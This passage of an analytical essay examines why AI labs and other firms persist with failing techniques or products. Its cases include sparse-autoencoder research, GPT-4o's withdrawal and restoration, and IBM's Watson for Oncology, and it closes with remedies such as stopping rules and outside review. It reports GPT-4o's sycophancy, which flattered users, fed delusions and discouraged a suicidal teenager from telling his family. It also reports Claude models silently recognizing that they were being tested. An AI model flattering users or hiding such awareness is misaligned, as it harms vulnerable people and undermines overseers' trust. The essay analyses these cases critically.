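Their proposed remedy was an SAE that works on the average activations from a whole turn of a conversation. An AI judge preferred its features 77% of the time for how completely they described a turn. They were less useful for picking the right turn out of ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for an ordinary SAE. Both tests compared one SAE with another. A harder test would measure whether the features reveal anything that a language model could not find by reading the conversation.

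Anthropic knew of the negative results, since Marks had debated them publicly, but it had forward-looking reasons to continue. It used SAEs mainly to find out what was happening inside its models, and even Nanda thinks they do this well. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, features related to fake or suspicious content had helped show that the model recognized when it was being tested. It is unclear whether Anthropic had a better alternative for this work, so the evidence fits reasonable persistence better than escalation.

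Anthropic was also developing alternatives. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences and another to rebuild the activations from the description. Kantamneni had led the 113-dataset study that found discouraging results for SAEs. The new tool helped Anthropic find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. On a benchmark where AI agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than the baselines.

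Another new method reads out the concepts a model is using at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version in *Circuits Updates* in October. In December, Lindsey wrote that over the past year the team had moved away from its long-term goal of fully explaining models by splitting them into interpretable parts, and was now concentrating on research likely to help with safety within 18 months. The change came about a year after Google DeepMind announced a similar one. One reason for it was concern that newer models write out less of their reasoning.

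Goodfire had the most obvious incentive to escalate, because it is a venture-funded company whose whole business is interpretability. Its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes training an SAE on one of Meta's language models, labeling the SAE's features automatically and using them to change the model's output. Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, discussed "breakthrough results in resolving superposition through sparse autoencoders" on a podcast, according to Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*.

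By February 2026 Goodfire had retired its SAE demo and the API that let programmers use the features in their own software. Later that year its researchers argued that superposition had been the wrong explanation for much of what SAEs were supposed to fix. The company may have retired the products because of low demand or high running costs, so their retirement is only weak evidence that it responded to the research. But it stopped defending the technique in public once its researchers had found something they preferred.

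Goodfire gave up a method but kept its goal, which was probably easier than giving up both. Its new position also helps its business, because it sells interpretability and would benefit if neural networks turned out to be easy to interpret. Publishing results in which its neuron-based methods lose to a linear probe would be stronger evidence that it can respond to bad news.

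## Products that stay in use after warnings

Google DeepMind could pause its research on sparse autoencoders without upsetting many people outside the field, but when a company withdraws a popular product, its customers may protest or stop paying. The best-documented case at an AI lab is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024 as the default model in ChatGPT.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites estimates that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o and reached $20.3 million that month, a record at the time. GPT-4o stayed the default model for 451 days. People inside the company credited it with large increases in daily users, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that To Vima republished.

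### The update that users preferred

GPT-4o was sycophantic, meaning it tended to please or agree with users at the expense of truth or their welfare. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that in March 2025 Altman and other leaders began to get odd emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and that Altman asked a few colleagues to look into it.

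In the same month, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published research on how ChatGPT affected people's well-being, including a monthlong study of 981 people. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the problems, because lonely or troubled people may also turn to a chatbot more. The safety researchers suggested reminding people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and that the idea lapsed for months. The criticism may have been fair, but a reminder is such a small precaution that it hardly needed strong evidence.

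Meanwhile, OpenAI was preparing its next update to GPT-4o. In the last stage of training, the model learns to produce responses that score well on several reward signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this and other changes had probably weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

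Before releasing a model, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behavior, and in-house experts talked to it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. The company then ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. None of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

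In the A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one candidate, which employees called HH, and were more likely to come back every day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly report sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the *Times* that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, and the difference matters because ignoring a specific warning is harder to excuse than ignoring a vague one.

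The A/B tests were also bad at detecting rare, serious harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test on 10,000 people would include about seven of them. Even if HH made all seven much worse, the average rating would barely move, and some of the seven might rate it highly.

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, April 25. Users immediately complained that it praised them too much. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

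In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On May 2 it said releasing the GPT-4o update despite the testers' doubts had been "the wrong call," and promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as reasons to block a launch.

### The version from March

OpenAI went back to a version from late March called GG. After the HH episode, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding by going back further. In its written explanations, OpenAI described GG as more balanced, which was true compared with HH, but did not mention that it was also sycophantic.

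GPT-4o remained the default for another 101 days. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. One man came to believe he was living in a computer simulation, and another came to believe he had discovered a formula that would break the internet. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and took his own life in April. The chatbot had sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. After his parents sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

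The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of delusions connected with chatbots and says most involve GPT-4o. That would be likely even if GPT-4o were no worse than other models, because most people were using it. Its successor, GPT-5, handled mental health problems better in a comparison by psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media, which is a stronger reason to suspect GPT-4o. An MIT lab also found that GPT-5 did better in simulated crises.

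None of these figures shows how many crises OpenAI would have prevented by returning to a pre-March version, because the published cases do not separate GG from earlier versions and some of the conversations began before OpenAI released HH. OpenAI did not know how common such crises were, because its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, and not yet for signs of distress. By June, however, its head of safety systems was giving colleagues a presentation on making ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users, so ignorance is a better explanation for the choice in April than for the later delay.

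### What the lawsuits allege

In November 2025, six adults and one teenager, or their families, filed seven lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide and delusions, and that OpenAI had knowingly released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). If true, the second claim would count against the original launch in May 2024 as well as the later updates.

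In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Not all of the newer cases concern GPT-4o. The teenager in the Lebanese family's lawsuit was talking to ChatGPT in March and April 2026, after OpenAI had removed that model.

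State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. They also cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent.

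The plaintiffs allege that the company put engagement ahead of safety, and they have a strong incentive to present its motives as badly as possible. If the allegation is true, the company was pursuing profit rather than escalating its commitment.

### Removal, protest and return

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed the old model from ChatGPT's menu for most users without warning. At the launch event, OpenAI had asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy, a joke that went badly. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes many complaints on Reddit, some about disrupted work routines and some about losing a companion. One user wrote, in a post with 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within three days of the launch, Altman had promised to bring the model back. OpenAI restored it for paying users, and Altman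 called its sudden removal a mistake.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13% said the writer depended on it for things like work. Many users objected especially to having no choice, and the posts that described this most forcefully tended to demand rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag, so the percentages describe the protest rather than ChatGPT's users in general. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) quotes similar reactions in Japanese, including one from someone who had cried all morning.

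OpenAI later said it restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. In September it began sending some sensitive conversations to other models, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. This probably made GPT-4o safer to keep, although many of its supporters resented the change.

During a public Q&A in late October, Altman said GPT-4o was "causing some users harm that they really didn't want," but promised that paying adults could keep it for now. Earlier that month, he had said that the company had reduced the serious mental health problems.

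OpenAI was also worried about growth. In October Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI describes its aim as healthy engagement and says people come back when ChatGPT is useful. That is often true, but people who have become dependent on a chatbot also come back every day, and a count of daily users does not separate the two groups.

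On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models had become warmer and easier to customize, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. People briefed on the decision told the *Journal* that the company had also found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm, a reason the announcement did not give.

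The 0.1% figure makes demand for GPT-4o look lower than it was. The percentage counted everyone who used ChatGPT, but only people paying at least $20 a month could use the model, and they had to pick it from a submenu for every new chat. Even 0.1% could amount to hundreds of thousands of people. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement. OpenAI removed the latest version of GPT-4o from its service for programmers, but according to Wu, a fixed version from November 2024 was still listed there in August 2026, so some developers could continue to use the model in their own software.

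### Testing OpenAI's decisions for escalation

OpenAI's release of HH was a misjudgment, but it cannot be escalation, because the update had not yet failed. The company had good test results and a complaint from experts that it couldn't measure. It released the update anyway, perhaps because it cared too much about how often users returned. OpenAI then de-escalated promptly by withdrawing HH. This was easy because the update was three days old, the previous version was ready, and the most vocal users wanted HH gone.

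Keeping GG is a more plausible candidate for escalation of commitment. OpenAI knew that GG was sycophantic and had older versions available. But the reported reason for keeping it was better math and coding, which would remain useful to people whatever OpenAI had spent on producing them. A company with no history with GG could have made the same choice in April if it saw sycophancy mainly as an annoyance.

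That reasoning became weaker as reports of delusions came in. A newcomer in July would have had much more reason to accept a small loss in coding ability for a less sycophantic chatbot, or to retrain the model quickly to fix the problem. OpenAI may have been waiting for GPT-5, which was due in August. If so, it also had to consider the trouble of changing the model twice. One could make a good case that OpenAI waited too long, but showing escalation would also require evidence that it was protecting its earlier decision or past work. The *Times* investigation contains no such evidence.

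OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August despite having good reason to think it less safe than GPT-5, but self-justification would have favored leaving it out. A company trying to justify its investment in GPT-4o would hardly have removed the model, let alone asked for a eulogy. OpenAI had also staked its reputation on GPT-5, so bringing back the older model was an embarrassment.

Expected revenue explains OpenAI's decision to keep offering GPT-4o better than escalation of commitment does. Suppose 400,000 people were each paying $20 a month mainly for GPT-4o. If they all canceled, OpenAI would lose $96 million a year. Many would have stayed, but OpenAI could not know how many, and customers angry enough to leave may not come back. Limiting the model to paying users fits this explanation, although it also reduced the number of people exposed to the model.

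The benefits to users were also a real reason to keep GPT-4o available. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the *Journal* that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt and later helped him manage chronic pain. Other people had built their work around it. Nobody has measured whether such benefits outweighed the harm, and people whose lives went badly wrong were less likely to join a campaign for the model.

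OpenAI restored GPT-4o with no end date. It would have done better to bring the model back for a fixed period, so that people could adjust, and to send sensitive conversations elsewhere from the first day. Users spent months asking Altman to promise that the model would stay. In November, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon, which suggests he thought bringing it back had been a mistake.

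User reactions explain most of what OpenAI did. It released HH because users liked it in tests, withdrew it when they complained, restored GPT-4o when they protested, and retired GPT-4o when few were choosing it. Escalation could explain why the company restored GPT-4o, but not why it twice changed course so quickly. The choice of GG fits the pattern less well, since users were not asking for that version in particular. Following users closely is good business and usually serves them too, but it is a poor way to detect sycophancy because people tend to like sycophantic models.

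### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology is an older case in which the company knew of problems and kept selling. Soon after its Watson computer system won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, IBM announced that it would offer the system for medical use. Four years later the promised revolution had not arrived, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*.

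IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended treatments for cancer patients. An investigation by the medical news site STAT, published in September 2017 and reprinted in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, found that these recommendations came from doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering, who specified how to treat particular kinds of patients. IBM's marketing had suggested that the product could find new approaches by reading vast amounts of medical research. When the investigation was published, IBM had been selling the product for three years and more than 50 hospitals had agreements to use it. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient for Watson products.

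Some customers stopped quickly. Oncologists at a hospital in Copenhagen dropped the project after finding that they agreed with Watson in only about 33% of cases. In Texas, the MD Anderson Cancer Center had been building a separate cancer adviser with IBM since 2013. It halted work in late 2016 after spending $62.1 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*. Auditors faulted the way the hospital had bought services for the project, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (2017), so the project's failure is only weak evidence about IBM's technology.

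At some hospitals, IBM's Watson agreed with doctors on up to 96% of cases for certain cancers, but this showed only that it could recommend what they already did. No independent study tested whether patients did better with it. One South Korean researcher thought a trial would be too risky for IBM, because hospitals were already buying the product and a poor result would be very bad for the company.

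In June and July 2017 Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM's health division, gave presentations that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations." KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* reports that IBM was promoting the product to hospitals worldwide at the time. According to Healthcare Dive, the slides included a crude dismissal of the product by a doctor at a Florida hospital that used it. Gizmodo Australia reports that the slides reached the division's management. Norden, who left the company in early August, nevertheless told STAT that IBM had not needed a clinical trial before selling the product, and compared such a trial to a randomized trial of parachutes.

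STAT published the contents of the slides in July 2018. IBM called the report inaccurate and out of date. *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) quotes IBM as saying that 230 hospitals were using its cancer and genomics products. IBM said these products had supported the care of 84,000 patients, almost double the number at the end of 2017. It also said it had released 11 software updates in a year and remained "absolutely committed" to the division. No patient was known to have been harmed.

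By that time IBM had spent almost $5 billion on health companies since 2015, and one of its executives had said in 2017 that it had "bet the ranch" on health care, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article reposted by Low (2018). In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the division's data and analytics business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm. The companies did not disclose the price, but Bloomberg reported that it was more than $1 billion. The two sums are not directly comparable, because IBM did not sell everything it had bought and had earned income from these businesses in the meantime.

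Watson for Oncology meets more of the conditions for escalation than GPT-4o does. IBM managers had unfavorable internal evidence about the system, which was then used to advise on the treatment of more patients. IBM had better alternatives, such as delaying new sales until an outside group had tested the system. The company's revenue had also been falling for more than five years, and it badly needed Watson to succeed.

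But IBM could point to forward-looking reasons for continuing. It valued the market for health technology at $200 billion, and updates might have fixed the faults described in the slides. Its avoidance of independent trials is better evidence of escalation, because a company that continues a project to learn whether it works should want a good test. IBM seems to have acted as if a bad result would hurt it more than a good one would help. A manager in the model by Kanodia and colleagues behaves the same way, because continuing protects the manager's reputation only while the bad news stays private. But a company that simply wants to keep selling might also avoid trials, so the case that this was escalation remains incomplete.

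Watson's critics gave too little weight to the argument that keeping it could improve care where there were no cancer specialists. A hospital in Mongolia without any followed its advice almost 100% of the time, and some patients there probably got better treatment than a general doctor would have given them. But because it had no specialists, the hospital was also the least able to notice a dangerous recommendation. In South Korea, a specialist could see that Watson was recommending a drug he would not normally use for such patients and citing a study of patients with more advanced cancer.

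### Why products are harder to stop than techniques

Researchers may be attached to a technique, but they are usually few, and their employer can give them other work. A consumer product can have millions of users, who owe the company nothing and do not have to accept its reasons for withdrawing it. Some users had spent months learning how to get good results from GPT-4o. They could not recover that time, but they would have to spend more learning a new model, so their objection to losing it was not a mistake in reasoning. The company then has to count their inconvenience as a reason against withdrawing the product, even if the product was a bad idea.

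Sycophancy makes it harder to withdraw a product after warnings. OpenAI trained updates to GPT-4o on users' choices between millions of pairs of answers, which favored whatever users liked, including agreement and praise. People became attached to the model and opposed its removal. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that such attachment is itself a safety concern. Protests are therefore weaker evidence of a product's value when the developer has trained the product to win approval. This doesn't mean that every protester was manipulated, and a company could easily use that idea to dismiss reasonable complaints.

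Arguments for and against keeping a product also reach a company at different times. OpenAI heard from GPT-4o's supporters within hours of removing it. Raine died in April 2025, his parents sued in August, and the coordinated cases may take years. A company that responds to whichever group it hears from first will tend to keep the product.

Income also gives a lab a reason to keep a product in use. A harmful product can earn many times what it costs, unlike a weak safety technique, which costs the lab money every month and will eventually be questioned by whoever controls the budget. Continued sales may even look like proof that the warnings were exaggerated, as IBM implied when it responded to reports of unsafe advice by citing the number of hospitals using its products.

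Much of the harm falls on people who have no part in the decision. One federal lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT played a role when a man killed his mother and then himself. The mother could not have protected herself by choosing a different chatbot. A judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause the suit, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

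Suppose keeping a model in use earns a company 10 units and gives most users benefits worth 5 units in total, but does 25 units of harm to other people. The net loss is 10 units. If the company expects to pay only 3 units in damages, it gains 7 by keeping the model. A manager who considered only the company's future gains and losses, without counting sunk costs or trying to justify an old decision, would therefore keep it. If the company expected to pay for half of the harm, it would lose 2.5 units by continuing, so it would stop.

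In the California cases, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, which would protect it from the stricter standards of product liability law. If the courts agree, plaintiffs will generally have to show that the company was careless, and OpenAI will probably pay for less of the harm its models cause.

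## What makes organizations stop, and the risk of stopping too soon

Making companies pay for the harm their products cause would do little to stop a lab that keeps funding a weak safety technique because its managers misjudge it. Researchers have tested several ways to bring about de-escalation, which means reducing or ending investment in a failing course of action. *Cutting Your Losses*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, counts both redirecting and abandoning a project as de-escalation. This is sensible because a failing project often has a part worth keeping. Google DeepMind, for example, paused its basic research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) but kept them as a tool.

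### Targets, accountability and lower stakes

In 1992, Simonson and Staw compared several remedies in an experiment where people decided how much more to invest in a choice that had turned out badly. People committed less to the losing option if minimum targets were fixed in advance and missing them would trigger a change of policy. They also committed less if they expected others to judge how they made the decision instead of how it turned out, or if the experimenters made failure less threatening. Accountability for the outcome tended to increase commitment. The researchers also asked some people to outline the pros and cons of each option, but concluded that people may need to be directed to particular parts of a decision rather than given general instructions.

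Other researchers repeated the accountability test twice and found no effect from judging people on their process, an idea that is attractive for research because good work often fails. The first test followed the original materials as closely as they could, and the second used more people and a stronger form of accountability. Lowering the stakes also has uncertain support. Dunegan tested a related remedy, reducing the risk of project failure, in a working organization and found that it did not help.

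A more specific reward may work better. Some companies give "failure awards" to managers whose promising but risky projects had to end. In an experiment, these awards made people more willing to take risks. Awards that emphasized ending a failing project early also significantly reduced escalation.

How well minimum targets work seems to depend on who sets them. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) tested five remedies on senior executives who had to decide whether to stop selling a failing product. Better information did not help much, and neither did rules the executives had set for themselves at launch. A predetermined rule worked better, as did bringing in a new person to make the decision, but no remedy removed the bias completely. In more recent experiments by Lee and colleagues, which fit this pattern, people escalated most when pursuing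 goals they had set themselves and least when pursuing goals they had inherited.

Even a rule set by someone else can backfire if the project only just misses it. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, asked MBA students whether a valve manufacturer should continue with a disappointing new product whose market share had slipped from 25.25% to 23.75%. Some students also read that the share had to be at least 25%. The table shows how many chose to continue.

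| Who made the decision | With the 25% rule | Without a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Students who had launched the product | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Students who had taken it over | 68.8% | 35.5% |

The rule nearly doubled the share of newcomers who continued. Among students who had launched the product, the difference could easily be due to chance. Liang proposes that the rule gave people an easier goal, and that a near miss made it seem within reach. The students may also have reasoned sensibly that a company with a 25% minimum would tolerate a share well below its plan, which makes 23.75% look less bad.

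In a second experiment, the case stated that the project should end if its share fell below 10%, and the share was 9.5%. Students given this rule were free to ignore it, and 60% chose to continue. A lab that wants its stopping rule to work should therefore say beforehand what it will do about a near miss, and give someone the job of enforcing the rule.

### Changing who decides

In experiments by Boulding and colleagues, a new decision-maker did slightly better than a predetermined rule. However, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) repeated and extended Staw's experiment to test whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation, and got mixed results. Dunegan's test in a working organization supported the idea only under some conditions.

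Banks provide better evidence because their accounts show when managers admit that loans have gone bad. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years. Turnover among senior managers predicted that a bank would set aside more money for loan losses and write off more bad loans. Loan losses did not predict turnover, so it is hard to explain the pattern as banks replacing managers whose loans had failed.

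New managers may see bad loans more clearly, but they also have a selfish reason to report losses quickly, since they can blame their predecessors and later results will look better by comparison. Turnover can also coincide with other changes at a bank. Sarkar's *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* addresses this problem by studying Indian banks whose chief executives left because they had reached retirement age, not because of the bank's performance. Their successors also set aside more money for future bad loans, and they lent less. A change of leader therefore seems to make a bank more cautious, though possibly because newcomers know less about the borrowers. Share prices fell afterwards, which could mean that investors learned the loans were worse than they had thought, or that they considered the new caution excessive.

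Replacing people also has drawbacks. Drexler and Schoar found in *Do Relationships Matter?* that borrowers whose loan officers were on leave were less likely to get new loans and more likely to miss payments or default. These effects were smaller when the bank expected the absence. A research lead also knows things that nobody has written down. A lab can avoid most of this loss by replacing only the person who decides on funding and leaving the research team in place to explain its work.

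### Reviews that people avoid

A remedy can fail because people avoid triggering it. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) studied a bank that gave extra monitoring to borrowers it had classified as risky. Loan officers became reluctant to classify borrowers that way. The policy gave the people who knew most about the loans a reason to delay admitting trouble. AI labs could create the same problem by reviewing only the projects that researchers report as failing. Reviewing every project on a fixed date gives researchers less reason to hide bad news.

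Regular reviews can also become a formality. *Stage-Gate Escalation* (Klingebiel and Esser, 2020) examined the phone maker Sony Ericsson, which made projects pass a series of reviews to limit its early commitment to them. Projects still escalated, and early business cases were so uncertain that they were hard to prove wrong, so passing a review was weak evidence of a project's prospects. Early research on a safety technique is at least as uncertain, and a team that has passed three such reviews may have learned only that nobody could prove its case wrong.

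Keil and Robey (1999) interviewed 42 information systems auditors about how troubled software projects changed course. The auditors reported that senior managers, internal auditors or outside consultants had usually triggered the change. The projects then mostly recovered or shrank because managers used existing resources better or changed how much they committed. Auditors are probably more likely to remember cases where auditors mattered. But the result fits the evidence from banks, since all three groups could review a project they hadn't designed.

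### The opposite error

People also quit projects they should finish. Heath (1995) argued that people often set a mental budget for a project and track their spending against it. When spending reached the budget, people in his experiments tended to stop even if the next investment was clearly worth making. They were more likely to overspend when they had no budget or could not easily track their costs.

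Suppose a lab expects a technique to be worth 50 units and budgets 50. After spending it all, the lab learns that 5 more units would certainly finish the work. The project as a whole will lose 5, but from this point finishing gains 45 and stopping gains nothing. A manager who stops because of the overall loss is still letting past spending decide, which is the usual sunk-cost mistake in the opposite direction. Budgets help control costs, but running out of budget is a reason to compare the remaining cost with the expected value before deciding whether to quit.

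Frequent reviews also increase the risk of stopping too soon when a technique needs years of work. Suppose a lab funds 20 techniques, 5 sound and 15 useless, and reviews them once a year. A sound technique passes each review 80% of the time and a useless one 30% of the time, independently of earlier reviews. The table compares two stopping rules after three years.

| Stopping rule | Sound techniques left (of 5) | Useless techniques left (of 15) |
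|---|---|---|
| Stop after one failed review | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Stop after two failed reviews | 4.5 | 3.2 |

The strict rule looks reasonable in any single year but ends almost half of the sound techniques. The lenient rule saves two more of them but also means funding about three more useless ones. That is a good trade if a working safety technique is worth much more than a few years of wasted research. But second chances will not help if the review measures something that a sound technique cannot do until its fifth year.

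Quitting too early can also make the next decision worse. In *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026) asked 126 managers to imagine reviewing an airbag sensor that was expected to miss all three company targets. Some first read that they had backed a brake sensor that failed. The others read that they had advised against the brake sensor and that a competitor had then succeeded with a similar one. The second group was more willing to fund the airbag sensor, by about 1.2 points on an 11-point scale. Every manager read about a past mistake, so the experiment cannot show whether rejecting a good product made people bolder or backing a bad one made them more careful.

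Strict stopping rules also affect which projects people propose. In a laboratory experiment, Klingebiel (2022), in *Motivating Innovation*, found that people who doubted their own ability often avoided innovative work when the company might end it early, while more confident people still chose it. Some of this selection may be useful, but it favors confident people, who are not necessarily the most skilled. Job security probably matters too. In a survey of academics about hypothetical grants, longer grants increased willingness to take risks only among tenured professors. A lab that ends projects quickly should therefore make clear that the researchers will keep their jobs.

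### Two weeks to find a useful result

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has published a procedure for deciding when to drop a line of research. Researchers set a limit on how long they will explore an idea, ideally two weeks, and pause every few days to ask whether they have found anything. At the end, they look for a practical downstream task, defined without reference to the technique, on which their insight makes a difference. If they cannot find one after a real effort, they should stop or try another approach. The team recommends at most one extension, with its own time limit, and a conversation with someone outside the project. It also recommends trying simple methods before complicated ones.

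The procedure mainly addresses unclear feedback and the habit of continuing by default. The outsider may also help reduce self-justification. Nanda says the aim is to learn to "fail fast", because most things researchers could work on are not fruitful.

Some evidence suggests that the team uses downstream tasks. Google DeepMind says these tasks led it to cut back on SAEs, and that it would have struggled to reach that conclusion with any confidence without them. However, the decision took most of a year. The company also describes several projects that its researchers supervised, but all of them produced something interesting, and none ended because its two weeks were up.

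A team that wanted to protect its project could easily evade the rule. Researchers may choose the task after they have their results, so a determined team can usually find one that makes its work look good. They may also continue if they see "signs of progress", and a new approach to the same problem starts a new two-week period. Google DeepMind allows all this deliberately, because the procedure is meant to help researchers who want to avoid fooling themselves.

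The more serious objection is that two weeks is too short. Lindsey's team at Anthropic and its collaborators spent a month or two exploring, without a clear goal, what a model's "Assistant" character is. They found a pattern in the model's activity that seemed to represent it, which led to practical questions, such as whether strengthening the pattern makes the model harder to jailbreak. A limit of two weeks and one short extension might have ended that project. Google DeepMind thinks looser limits suit Lindsey's team, which has excellent judgment and early access to new models.

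One reader objected more broadly that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. This is true, but we remember far fewer of the people whose open-ended research led nowhere. Google DeepMind concedes that short time limits may prevent some breakthroughs, and that its own researchers disagree about how much undirected work to do. It allows more time for work that is slow to produce results, such as designing new kinds of models. It also believes that researchers persist too long more often than they quit too soon, though it gives no count of either.

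### Blocking a launch

After withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch. It said it would block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if it could not measure them well and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, to run an early trial with volunteers.

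The promise addresses a weakness in OpenAI's decision-making, which had let good user ratings outweigh experts' doubts. If the company keeps its promise, a serious warning can now outweigh a good score even when the warning is vague.

Outsiders can hardly tell whether it does. When the company blocks a launch, the public has no product to examine, and the company did not promise to report such cases. It also did not say who could block a launch or how many experts would need to have doubts, so managers could weigh the warning, approve the model and still claim to have followed the new process. Publishing a yearly count of launches delayed over behavior, with a sentence on each, would make this harder.

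The promise also applies only to launches. OpenAI returned to the March version of GPT-4o, which was already in use and did not need a new approval. A company that wants to catch problems after release needs a second rule that requires someone to decide again whether to keep a deployed model when new evidence about it emerges.

### Risk reports and outside reviewers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months, in which Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. The report must also discuss whether certain decisions to use models internally between reports still seem reasonable. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve the report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks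 that competitors' models already pose.

These reports make it harder for managers to hide bad news and continue a risky course. Outside reviewers add a check because they have no earlier decision to defend. The policy bars them from having a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and says they should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income or reputation. They see a nearly complete report and can publish their criticisms.

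Anthropic has used at least part of this system, since it has published Risk Reports and METR has reviewed a section of one. But outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and its public version leaves out so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions. The Trust can request a review in other cases.

Anthropic decides for itself whether a model has crossed the threshold, so it has the same kind of incentive as the loan officers who avoided the risky category. It still declared in November 2026 that it had reached the threshold, though it had revised the definition that July. Under the new definition, the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to catch a self-reinforcing process, and that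 steady progress may simply stay steady. That is a fair argument, but a company that can redefine its own threshold can also do so for worse reasons.

Heavy redaction of Anthropic's reports is harder to hide because the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each declare that a report leaves out too much, and at least 200 employees receive the full text. Staff can report violations anonymously. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

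None of these reviewers can stop a model, and their reviews are not a stopping rule because no finding automatically triggers a stop. Now that Anthropic has removed its general pledge to pause, a highly critical review would usually leave the decision about whether to stop with the executives who approved the report. The review could still embarrass them or persuade their colleagues, which is some protection against escalation.

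### An example of a stopping rule

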